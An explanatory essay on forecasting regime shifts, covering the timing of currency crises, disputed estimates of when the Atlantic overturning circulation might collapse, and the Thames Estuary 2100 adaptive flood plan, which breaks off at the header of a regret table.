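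A hypothetical country has 50 billion crowns in circulation and a fixed rate of 10 crowns to the dollar. Its reserves are worth 20 billion crowns, the government creates 1 billion crowns a month, and α/β is six months. The reserves would last 20 months, but according to the formula the attack comes at month 14.

| Month | Reserves without an attack (billion crowns) | Shadow rate (crowns per dollar) |
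|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 17 | 3 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 11.2 |

Working backwards shows why. If nobody attacked, the reserves would run out at month 20 and the price of a dollar would jump from 10 crowns to 11.2. Anyone who had bought dollars for 10 crowns just beforehand would make 12% almost instantly. Investors who see this coming buy at month 19, which uses up the reserves then and makes the price jump to 11.0. That jump is also predictable, so they move to month 18, and so on. The gain shrinks with each step and reaches zero at month 14.

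Investors have no reason to buy dollars before month 14. At month 10, they would pay 10 crowns for a dollar that would be worth only 9.2 once the currency floated. At month 14, they buy the last 6 billion crowns' worth of reserves at once. The exchange rate then starts to slide by 0.2 crowns a month, without a sudden jump. Someone who had watched only the exchange rate would have seen nothing unusual until the reserves were gone.

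If the government created 2 billion crowns a month, the reserves would last 10 months without an attack, half as long as before, but the attack would come after 4 months and take the remaining 12 billion. Feenstra and Taylor's textbook gives the general rule that faster growth in domestic credit brings the collapse sooner and makes the loss of reserves larger.

### Dating the end requires a successor model

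A forecaster who knew only how fast the reserves were falling would predict month 20. The formula's other term, six months, depends on how people will behave once the currency floats, so the forecaster needs a model of the floating rate even to predict when the fixed rate will end.

The timing of the attack depends just as much on the policy that investors expect after the collapse. If they expect the government to stop creating money once the currency floats, the shadow rate doesn't reach 10 until month 20, when the reserves run out and the exchange rate stays where it was. If they expect the government to double its money creation to 2 billion a month, the attack comes at month 8. The reserves, the deficit and the exchange rate are identical in all three versions until the attack, so a forecaster couldn't use them to determine whether it will come at month 8, 14 or 20. Agénor, Bhandari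 and Flood's survey, *Speculative Attacks and Models of Balance of Payments Crises* (1991), covers versions of the model with different regimes after the collapse.

Investors who hear that a fixed rate will fail in 20 months make it fail sooner by acting on the forecast, whereas drivers can prevent a predicted queue. A forecast of collapse in month 14 stays correct even if everybody knows it, because the calculation already includes investors' reaction.

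This precision depends on the government doing nothing but selling reserves until they run out. Flood and Kramer compared the model with an attack on the Greek drachma in May 1994. Greece did not have a strictly fixed rate, but it was limiting the drachma's fall while borrowing heavily, and it was about to lift its last controls on short-term capital movements. In one week, the Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion, a quarter of its liquid reserves, defending the currency. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185%, which made it extremely expensive to borrow drachmas to sell, and the attack failed. The model helps explain why investors attacked, but it leaves out the central bank's response.

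### When the date is not determined

In *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1984), the economist Maurice Obstfeld raised a deeper objection to the backward reasoning, which starts from a final date at which the fixed rate must fail. He described a country with no such date. Its domestic credit rises and falls but does not grow over time, so the fixed rate could last forever. Even so, investors might attack if they expected the crisis itself to push the government into creating money.

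Suppose the imaginary country balances its budget when it has 5 billion crowns of reserves left. If investors expect the budget to stay balanced whatever happens, the shadow rate is 9 crowns to the dollar, and anyone who joined an attack would lose money. If they expect the government to resume creating 1 billion crowns a month after a collapse, the shadow rate is 10.2. Each investor then gains by attacking if the others attack, but if nobody attacks, the fixed rate survives. Either outcome is possible with the same reserves and the same budget.

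Obstfeld modeled the trigger for a run as a lottery and found that a range of probabilities of a run was consistent with the model. The country's interest rates could stay above foreign rates the whole time, as Mexico's did. A forward discount therefore does not prove that a fixed rate is doomed, since it may reflect investors' fear of a collapse that only their fear would cause.

Later models also represented governments' choices more realistically. When Britain left Europe's system of linked exchange rates in 1992, it was weighing unemployment and high interest rates against its commitment to the system. Printing money to cover a deficit was not the cause. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, showed how high unemployment could make such a crisis possible.

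In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996), Krugman replied that the date was undetermined only because the new models left out any worsening trend. He considered a government that weighs the cost of an overvalued currency against the damage to its reputation from devaluing. When investors expect a devaluation, interest rates rise and it costs more to keep the exchange rate fixed.

Suppose such a government would devalue without an attack if its currency were 10% overvalued, and would give in to an attack at 5%. Between the two, the fixed rate survives if investors expect it to and fails if they don't. But if everyone knows that the overvaluation will keep growing past 10%, investors can reason backwards as before, and the crisis comes at 5%. If there is an even chance that it will worsen in the next period, Krugman's condition leaves the outcome open only between 5% and 6.7%. (A shortcut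 later in the paper gives 7.5% for the upper end, which does not follow from the condition.)

Krugman also argued that investors who doubt a government's determination can attack its currency early to test it, with a second attack following, so their doubts need not make the timing arbitrary. Sweden defeated an attack in September 1992 with very high interest rates, then let its currency float on 19 November. Someone who knew only about November might conclude that an attack would have worked at any time that autumn.

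Obstfeld answered in a comment published with Krugman's paper. He agreed that a fixed rate on an unsustainable trend must fail, but not that the trend always determines when. The overvaluation depends on what people expected earlier. If unions expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which make the country's exports more expensive and the currency more overvalued. Obstfeld also pointed out that interest rates often rose only shortly before a crisis. Krugman attributed this to short-sighted investors, but Obstfeld questioned how such investors could carry out the long backward calculation.

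In another comment on the paper, Garber argued that data cannot distinguish between the two kinds of model, because an attack that seems to have no cause may be a response to a future policy that investors expect and researchers cannot observe. After the Asian crisis of 1997–98, Krugman conceded in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999), "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right".

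The concession does not affect the backward reasoning where the end is inevitable and investors know it. Forecasters can rarely be sure of either, so they are usually safer saying whether a fixed rate is secure, vulnerable or doomed than naming the month it will collapse. In his 1999 account of currency crises, Krugman uses much the same division and notes that the width of the middle range is hard to measure. A country in that range can act to reduce its vulnerability, for example by building up reserves or committing itself credibly to what it would do after an attack.

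### The Lucas critique

Governments also use forecasting models to choose policies, and a change of policy can itself start a new regime. The economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticised the standard way of using these models. Economists estimated relations between variables such as income, spending, prices and output from past data, then simulated the effects of a different policy, assuming that the relations would stay the same. Lucas pointed out that the relations result from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes both the decisions and the relations.

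One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In his version, businesses produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for higher demand for its own product. Suppose inflation varies around 2%, everyone expects 2%, and each percentage point above that raises output by 0.5%. An economist would find a stable relation in the data and calculate that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. But if the government aimed for 6% permanently, people would come to expect it and output would return to normal.

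An estimate can also be too low. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is in force one year in six, on average. Firms hurry to use it before it disappears. He calculated that its effect would be about 4.5 times as large as an estimate that assumed firms would treat it as permanent.

Lucas praised the short-term accuracy of the forecasting models of the time, which forecasters maintained by adjusting the models whenever recent errors all went the same way. He argued that this accuracy was no evidence of how the same models would perform under a new policy. The peso's good record within one regime was likewise a poor guide to what would happen outside it.

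The critique applies to the model of Flood and Garber, which allows for what investors expect after the collapse but assumes that people's demand for money responds to interest rates in the same way before and after. Data from the fixed-rate period are a weak test of this assumption, because domestic interest rates then follow foreign ones and may hardly vary. The critique does not show that any particular relation will change, or by how much. Many economists who accepted its logic doubted that it explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

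Lucas saw some hope of forecasting a new policy's effects if the government adopted it as a rule that people had discussed and understood. If the government instead made a series of unexplained decisions, people would work out the policy only gradually, and economists could not predict how people's behaviour would change while they were learning it. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

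## Estimating when the Atlantic overturning circulation might collapse

Investors who act on a forecast that a fixed exchange rate will end can make it end sooner. Climate scientists who try to date the collapse of an ocean current do not have this problem, because the current does not respond to forecasts. But nobody has ever measured such a collapse as it happened. These scientists have only indirect evidence from the last ice age, whereas researchers who studied the peso could learn from earlier devaluations.

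The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. The heat from the northward flow keeps northern Europe's winters mild. According to *Atlantic overturning*, changes in the circulation also affect sea level, Atlantic hurricanes and the monsoons of India and the Sahel.

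The circulation partly sustains itself. It brings salt north, and salt makes the water denser, which helps it sink. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, so less water sinks and the circulation weakens further. The oceanographer Henry Stommel suggested in 1961 that the circulation might therefore have two stable states, on and off. Warming and meltwater from Greenland could push it past a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it switches to the other state. Undoing the last small change that pushed it over would not necessarily restore it.

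### Critical slowing down

To estimate when a fixed exchange rate would end, economists needed a model of what would follow it. Early-warning signals are meant to detect an approaching regime change using only data from the present regime. Near many tipping points, a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. Similarly, if a bowl gets shallower, a ball inside it takes longer to roll back to the middle after a knock, so someone who sees only the ball can infer that the bowl is changing.

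In the simplest model, a quantity X returns to its normal level μ at a rate λ while random disturbances of size σ push it around:

dX = −λ(X − μ)dt + σdB

Two statistics then depend on λ:

variance = σ²/2λ

autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

Autocorrelation measures how closely each measurement resembles the previous one, taken a time Δt earlier. A value near 1 means the two are nearly the same. The table shows how monthly measurements change as λ falls, with σ² fixed at 0.3.

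| Recovery rate λ (per year) | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 16 months | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 40 months | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Rising variance or autocorrelation does not prove that a tipping point is near, because variance also rises if the disturbances get larger, and autocorrelation also rises if they last longer.

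The signals also take a long time to detect. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) tested them in a detailed climate model, where they gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Scientists have measured the real circulation continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline would take 29 to 67 years of such measurements, which means waiting until between 2033 and 2071.

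### A date for the collapse

Because the direct record is short, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea-surface temperatures as an indirect measure, or fingerprint, of the AMOC. The subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, should cool relative to the rest of the ocean when the AMOC brings less heat. They took monthly temperatures for the gyre from 1870 to 2020 and removed the seasonal cycle. They then subtracted twice the change in the global average, because they estimated that global warming had about twice its average effect on the gyre.

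They calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving 50-year window. Both had been above their estimated natural range since about 1970, with each window dated by its midpoint. They concluded that the AMOC was probably moving towards a tipping point, and set out to estimate the date.

For this they needed to assume what kind of tipping point it was. They chose a saddle-node bifurcation, also called a fold, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. With F for whatever is pushing the AMOC towards collapse (the paper uses λ for this), their equation is

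dX = −(A(X − m)² + F)dt + σdB

While F is negative, the circulation has a stable state at m + √(|F|/A) and an unstable one at m − √(|F|/A). If X falls below the unstable state, it keeps falling. As F rises, the two states move closer together, and at F = 0 they merge, leaving no stable state to prevent a collapse. The authors assumed that F was constant until some year and has risen linearly since.

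The recovery rate near the stable state is λ = 2√(A|F|), so if F changes linearly over time, so does λ². The first method estimated λ² in each window, fitted a line and extended it to zero. The best-fitting line began in 1924 and reached zero in 2057. The forecast extrapolates an increase of less than two months in the fitted recovery time, from about 3.9 months in 1924 to 5.7 months in the mid-1990s, the middle of the last window.

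The second method, maximum likelihood, finds the parameters that make the whole temperature record most probable, and it gave an estimated collapse date of 2065. Repeating the estimate on 1,000 records simulated from the fitted equation gave a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109. A large random disturbance could tip the circulation earlier.

The figures above are the corrected ones. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint of April 2023 gave 2057, with an interval of 2034–2128. The journal version that July kept the central date but changed the interval to 2025–2095. *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) reported a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had posted corrected code eleven months earlier, in the archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2024). News reports that a collapse could come as early as 2025 were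 based on the version with the error.

The choice of fingerprint changed the estimated date much more than the bug did. When the authors subtracted the global average once, as earlier researchers had, instead of twice, the date moved from 2065 to 2123, outside their main 95% interval. They reported this result but still predicted a collapse around mid-century "with high confidence". They also acknowledged that the true uncertainty would be larger if other mechanisms were involved, and that the collapse might be only partial.

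### Changing the data and the equation

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2023, published in *Science Advances* in 2024), Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues ran the same method with other data and assumptions. They accepted that slower recovery in the gyre probably meant the AMOC was becoming less stable, but not that anyone could use this to predict when it would collapse.

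They first simulated systems whose behaviour they knew. One was a linear system with a trend and long-lasting disturbances, but no tipping point. In 1,000 runs, the method nearly always predicted one before 2200. They then applied the test that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used to check how well their equation fitted the data. The equation fitted the simulated data about as well as the Atlantic record, so a good fit could not show whether it was right.

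Next they tried a different fingerprint, the temperature difference between the North and South Atlantic. The estimated collapse date varied widely and was sometimes infinite. They also tried other temperature datasets. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the dataset behind the original forecast fills gaps with values close to the average. This makes early ocean temperatures look less variable than they were. As measurements become more frequent, the variance in the dataset rises even if the ocean has not changed.

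ScienceBlog reports that the dates in the published version ranged from 2050 to 8065. The study came out before the correction, but a later paper, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026), used the corrected method and still found a spread of thousands of years. The later paper also examined the equation itself.

The equation has a tipping point whatever its parameters, much as the 1960 population equation reached infinity for any positive k. Fitting it to data therefore assumes a collapse and estimates only its timing. Morr and colleagues replaced the squared term with a cubic, which allows either a tipping point or a smooth decline. The new equation's best fit, which had no collapse, matched the same record at least as well and scored better on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters.

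They then simulated records from this cubic equation, in which no collapse was coming, and applied the original method to them. It produced dates clustered around the middle of this century. If the method gives a mid-century date whether or not the AMOC is going to tip, getting one from the real record is very weak evidence of tipping.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had defended their equation by arguing that it describes every system close to a fold, and that it fitted curves from older climate models well even far from the tipping point. Ben-Yami and colleagues replied that the mathematical result holds only very near the fold, and that nobody had measured how good the fits were. The mathematical justification is therefore weakest for the forecasts that would give the most warning, because a circulation still decades from collapse may be too far from the fold for the result to apply.

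Morr and colleagues found problems even assuming the equation is right. The fitting procedure included a penalty that discouraged small values of A. They simulated records with a true collapse date of 3924, and for one choice of parameters the supposed 95% interval almost never contained that date. The procedure worked much better near the values Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated, but nobody knows whether those values are correct. Without the penalty, the interval for the real record became 2042 to 2834, or 2042 to 5108 with improved code. Removing the penalty moved the early end by only five years but the late end by centuries or millennia.

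They also found that the original calculation had missed a step in weighting grid cells by area and had included cells covered by sea ice, where the water is always at freezing point. After they fixed both errors, variance and autocorrelation no longer passed the original paper's own test for an unusual rise. This may be their most damaging finding, because it undermines that paper's warning as well as its estimated date of collapse.

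### False alarms

Many researchers have tested early-warning signals on past collapses, such as sudden climate shifts recorded in ice cores or lakes that filled with algae. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains why finding the signal before most of these collapses can be misleading evidence that the method works.

They took their title from a Californian criminal case. A prosecutor argued that the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description was less than 1 in 12 million. The court convicted the defendant, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so the probability that someone who matches is innocent differs from the probability that an innocent person matches.

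The corresponding mistake in early warning is to confuse how often collapse follows a signal with how often a signal precedes collapse. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 systems are approaching a tipping point, and that a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the stable ones. It raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third are correct. A researcher who looked only at the systems that collapsed would see that the test flagged 90% of them but would miss the 95 false alarms.

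Boettiger and Hastings also showed that a record of past collapses may contain misleading signals. They repeatedly simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Births and deaths were random, but conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching. By chance, the population collapsed in 266 runs. (The paper gives the total as both 20,000 and 1,000.) Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise.

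This happened because a population that dies out by chance first has a run of bad luck in which each count is close to the last one and far from the average, which raises both statistics. Most populations that begin such a run recover, but someone who studied only the 266 would count the signals as successful warnings.

A model of an approaching tipping point did better, giving no false alarm for any of the 266. That favours methods like the one later used by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, who also calculated how far their statistics would vary in a stable system instead of only looking for a rising trend. But Boettiger and Hastings cautioned that researchers who fit a model can still commit the fallacy, and Ben-Yami and colleagues showed in simulations that such a method can still raise false alarms when the equation is wrong.

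In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings agreed that the field needed a decision-theoretic approach, which weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed warning. They preferred repeated experiments to historical cases, because an experimenter can count the systems that do not collapse. Such experiments are possible with lakes and laboratory populations, but not with the Atlantic, because there is only one. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" problem, since nobody can check a prediction method against earlier events of the same kind.

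Lohmann adds that slower recovery does not indicate which state the circulation will enter next. The circulation may have several alternative states, including ones in which it stops in only part of the North Atlantic. If a correct alarm preceded a partial collapse, a government that had prepared for a complete one would have the wrong plan.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence on whether the AMOC is weakening is mixed. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning that a tipping point is approaching, but *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reports evidence against past weakening. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) found a possible physical sign of a coming collapse.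 In a detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward drift since 1993, but no such jump.

Climate models now give more reason for concern about the long run than they used to. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), none of the current generation of models showed an abrupt collapse before 2100, although the IPCC had lowered its confidence in that finding. Researchers have since extended some of the simulations to 2300. The deep circulation shut down in every extended simulation under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under each of the other emission scenarios.

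In *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026) ask whether to believe these results. Scientists had long suspected that the models made the AMOC too stable, but the paper considers whether they make it too unstable, partly because direct measurements show no significant downward trend and partly because some models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases. It lists ways to check, such as comparing coarse models with ones detailed enough to include ocean eddies, but does not conclude that the models are too unstable.

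In the extended simulations, the deep mixing of water in the far north fails first, over 20 to 30 years. The deep circulation takes 50 to 100 years to shut down because the dense water that drives it drains away slowly. If the real ocean behaves like this, measurements of deep mixing could give decades of warning before the full effects. The shutdown might already be hard to stop when the warning came, so the warning would be more useful for adapting than for prevention.

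The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. In the model used in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), the circulation survived 5.5 °C of global warming when carbon dioxide rose very slowly, by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2 °C when carbon dioxide rose faster. The formulas for variance and autocorrelation require a system to stay close to equilibrium. A system that changes this quickly does not, and it can tip before reaching the threshold those formulas would give.

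The circulation may also have no tipping point. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, warmed a different climate model by up to 10 °C. The circulation became weak enough to count as collapsed by the usual definition, but it declined steadily as temperatures rose and recovered promptly when they fell. Because models differ on whether a threshold exists, their results cannot establish when the real ocean would cross one.

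The date also depends on emissions. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the pressure on the AMOC would keep rising at a constant rate. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that, for carbon dioxide, this matches only the most extreme of the standard scenarios, in which fossil fuel use grows rapidly and there is no climate policy. If governments cut emissions and 2065 passes without a collapse, that will not show whether the estimate was right.

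### What governments did without a date

In September 2025, Iceland's National Security Council designated a possible AMOC collapse a national security risk. Climate minister Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson had briefed the government after research published that August raised "grave concerns", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. The designation lets the government plan for worst cases (Withers and Jacobsen, 2025, *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current's possible collapse*). Ministries are looking at energy, food, infrastructure and transport, according to To Vima's *Iceland labels Atlantic current collapse a national security threat*. Down To Earth's *Another Ice Age?* reports that ministries and weather services elsewhere in northern Europe are considering the risk in their climate adaptation plans.

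Iceland could justify its response without assuming that the collapse would come in 2065. It needed only to believe that a collapse within the next several decades was possible, that it would be disastrous, and that preparing would take a long time. Contingency plans cost little compared with losing the fishing industry or having sea ice around the country. Plans for securing food and fuel would also be useful in other emergencies.

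Britain paid for research through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Forecasting Tipping Points programme has funded 27 projects, according to Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks. ARIA also funded Morr and colleagues, who concluded that nobody should give specific dates to the public or policymakers. Better monitoring is worth more when the date is unknown, so this spending did not depend on the original forecast either. It does depend on a collapse giving some detectable warning and on the instruments running long enough beforehand. A collapse caused by a chance disturbance might give no useful warning.

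Scientists on both sides of the dispute want rapid cuts in emissions. Niklas Boers, a co-author of both critical papers, said that large uncertainties call for more caution than a precise date would. That follows if an early collapse is plausible and would do far more harm than preparing too soon. The intervals without the penalty still begin in 2042, which suggests an early collapse is plausible, but the cubic equation's best fit has no collapse, which makes it less so. The case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on settling this, because cuts also reduce other damage from warming.

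Some decisions depend on the date, such as whether a government might rebuild harbours for sea ice, replace its heating systems or move farming elsewhere. These measures could be urgent if the circulation collapsed in 2042 and a waste of money if it lasted until 2834. A government could make the cheap preparations now and tie the expensive ones to a measurement, such as deep mixing, much as London's flood planners tied theirs to sea level.

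## The Thames flood plan and decisions made without a trusted forecast

London's flood planners had to decide how to protect the city until 2100 without knowing how far the sea would rise. Engineers traditionally set the height of a flood wall from past records. They might estimate the water level with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, then build a little higher. This relies on stationarity, which *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) defines as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". In effect, engineers assumed that water levels would keep varying within the same range for as long as the wall stood.

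Milly and colleagues argued that climate change had made the assumption untenable, at a time when the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, expects sea levels that now occur once a century to occur every year by 2100 (*Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021).

There was no better forecast to replace the old records. The climate models of the 2000s left out some of the ways ice sheets lose ice, so they probably underestimated how far the sea could rise. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of the worst cases.

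### Four pathways

The Thames Barrier is a row of ten steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in east London. Britain built it after a storm surge in 1953 killed people and caused extensive damage around the eastern part of the estuary. It opened in 1984, and its designers expected it to last until 2030. The gates normally stay open and close when a dangerous tide is coming.

Upstream of the barrier, the river walls only have to hold back ordinary high tides. Downstream, where the barrier gives no protection, they have to hold back storm tides too. As the sea rises, storm tides eventually become too high for the barrier and the downstream walls. Ordinary high tides also threaten the upstream walls more often, so the barrier has to close more often. If it closes too often, engineers have no time to maintain it. The Agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year.

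The Environment Agency began its Thames Estuary 2100 project in 2002, spent six years and about £16 million on it, and published the final plan in 2012. The planners started with the defences, working out how much extra water each could handle and what could replace it beyond that point. Planners would usually have started with the most likely sea level and looked for the best design for it.

The planners used a central estimate that extreme water levels would rise 90 cm by 2100. Their worst case was initially a rise of 4.2 m, which they reduced to 2.7 m after further modelling and a closer look at evidence from the distant past. They used the worst case to check that London would still have an option if it happened, without claiming to know its probability.

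The plan had four main pathways:

- **Improve the existing system.** Once extreme water levels had risen 20–30 cm, the Agency would raise smaller defences. At 60–70 cm it would rotate the barrier's gates further than their normal closed position, so that they could hold back slightly higher tides. At 80–90 cm it would rebuild the barrier to be higher. This pathway could handle a rise of about 2.3 m.
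- **Add flood storage.** Four areas of marsh would fill during a storm tide and lower its peak, so the existing barrier would last longer.
- **Build a new barrier** further downstream.
- **Build a barrage**, which would keep the tide out permanently and have locks for ships. This was the option for a rise of 4.2 m.

The pathways do not diverge until the water has risen by more than 50 cm, and even then switching between them is cheap at first. People who disagreed about the sea level in 2100 could therefore agree on what to do for the next few decades.

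### Thresholds and lead time

Each major step must be finished by the time a measured value reaches a set threshold. The thresholds below come from the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021). Heights are in metres above the UK's standard zero, which is close to average sea level. A 1-in-1,000 level has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year.

| Step | Threshold | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
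|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls | 1-in-1,000 level at Southend exceeds 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls | Average of 50 barrier closures a year | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | Lead time before the next row | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 1-in-1,000 level at the barrier exceeds 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | Average of 50 barrier closures a year | 2100 | 2090 |

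Because the threshold is when the work must be finished, the trigger for starting it has to come earlier:

trigger level = threshold level − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose the water rises 1 cm a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan, approve and build. The Agency then has to decide while the water is still 30 cm below the threshold. If the rise speeds up to 1.5 cm a year, the water reaches the threshold in 20 years, and London has weaker protection than planned for ten years. If the rise slows to 0.5 cm a year, the barrier is ready 30 years early.

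The plan therefore still needs forecasts, but errors in them do less harm. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the deadlines may change if projections change, but the heights of the defences will not. If the forecast is wrong, the Agency still builds the defences to the right height but at the wrong time, and it can correct the timing as measurements come in.

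### What the reviews changed

The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* commits the agency to a review every five years and an updated plan every ten. The reviews cover ten indicators. Some are physical, such as sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, erosion and the condition of the walls. Others include the number of barrier closures, the people and property at risk, and public attitudes to flooding.

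In its 2021 review, the Environment Agency reported that the sea at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had anticipated, which is why the 2070 deadline for the barrier did not change.

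Three deadlines did move. The deadline for raising the upstream walls a second time came forward from 2100 to 2090. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains the other two changes. One was to the deadline for first raising the upstream walls, which came forward by 15 years, to 2050. The Agency had raised its projection of future sea level and its estimate of today's spring tides, the largest of the regular high tides, and it had a better model of barrier closures. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe how the model simulates many possible futures, combining sea-level rise with storm surges, river flow and errors in tide forecasts. It also includes natural cycles that make tides higher in some years. At the peak of a cycle, the barrier has to close more often than a smooth trend would suggest.

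The Agency moved the deadline for choosing what to do about the barrier from 2050 to 2040 because it decided that planning and approval would take longer than it had assumed. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Both original estimates of lead time were too low, although lead time is much easier to study than the future of the Antarctic ice sheet.

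The review also changed the ranking of the options. In 2012 the Agency favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options were much closer, so the Agency kept all of them open and will reassess them by 2030. If it had committed to one in 2012, it would have relied on a comparison that was out of date about ten years later.

### Robust Decision Making

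The Thames planners tested their options against a handful of sea-level scenarios. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a way to test plans against far more scenarios. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and it became known as Robust Decision Making. A robust plan does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan for any of them.

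Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved in a decision agree on their goals, the main uncertainties and one or more plans to test.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that distinguish the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
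4. The group compares the alternatives, or revises the plan to deal with its weaknesses and tests it again.

In 2007, RAND used this process to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 25-year plan, published in 2005, did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing if the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

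The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, but the plan failed mainly when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of it reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan generally worked. The supplier now knew to monitor these three factors, which it could not have learned from a single rainfall forecast.

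RAND then tested a version with the same early investments, but in which the supplier would compare projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap was too large. This change alone cut failures from about 120 of the 200 futures to about 30. The supplier eventually chose an adaptive plan with more water recycling and more storage for dry years, which failed in 25. These counts are not probabilities, because nobody knows whether the futures are equally likely.

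### Adaptive pathways

Robust Decision Making is good at finding where a plan fails, but planners also need to know what to do next and in what order. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, presents a general method for deciding this, which builds on plans like the one for the Thames.

For each measure, planners first find its adaptation tipping point, the conditions in which it no longer meets its objectives. Unlike the tipping point of an ocean current, this doesn't require an abrupt change in the sea. A wall might stop giving the required protection once the sea has risen 40 cm, which takes 100 years at 4 mm a year, 40 years at 10 mm, and 20 years at 20 mm. Engineers can calculate the 40 cm threshold with some confidence, even if they don't know which of the three dates is right.

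Planners then work out which measures could take over at each tipping point. They draw the results like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where a city can switch measures. Some lines lead to a dead end, and others become unavailable if nobody protects them, for example if developers build houses on a marsh meant for flood storage.

Keeping an option open can require action decades in advance. The Environment Agency plans to secure land for a new barrier by 2050, and until it chooses an option, it needs land rights for all of them. It has identified 4 km² at Long Reach and 7 km² near Gravesend.

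### A worked example with regret

Planners who refuse to assign probabilities can compare strategies by their regret, the difference between what a strategy costs in a particular future and what the best strategy for that future would have cost. Under the minimax regret rule, they choose the strategy whose largest regret across all the futures considered is smallest.

In this invented example, a city can choose from three strategies and faces three possible rises in sea level. Costs are in billions of pounds and include flood damage. Regret is in brackets. The last column shows the expected cost if the probabilities of a low, medium and high rise are 60%, 35% and 5%.

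| Strategy | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
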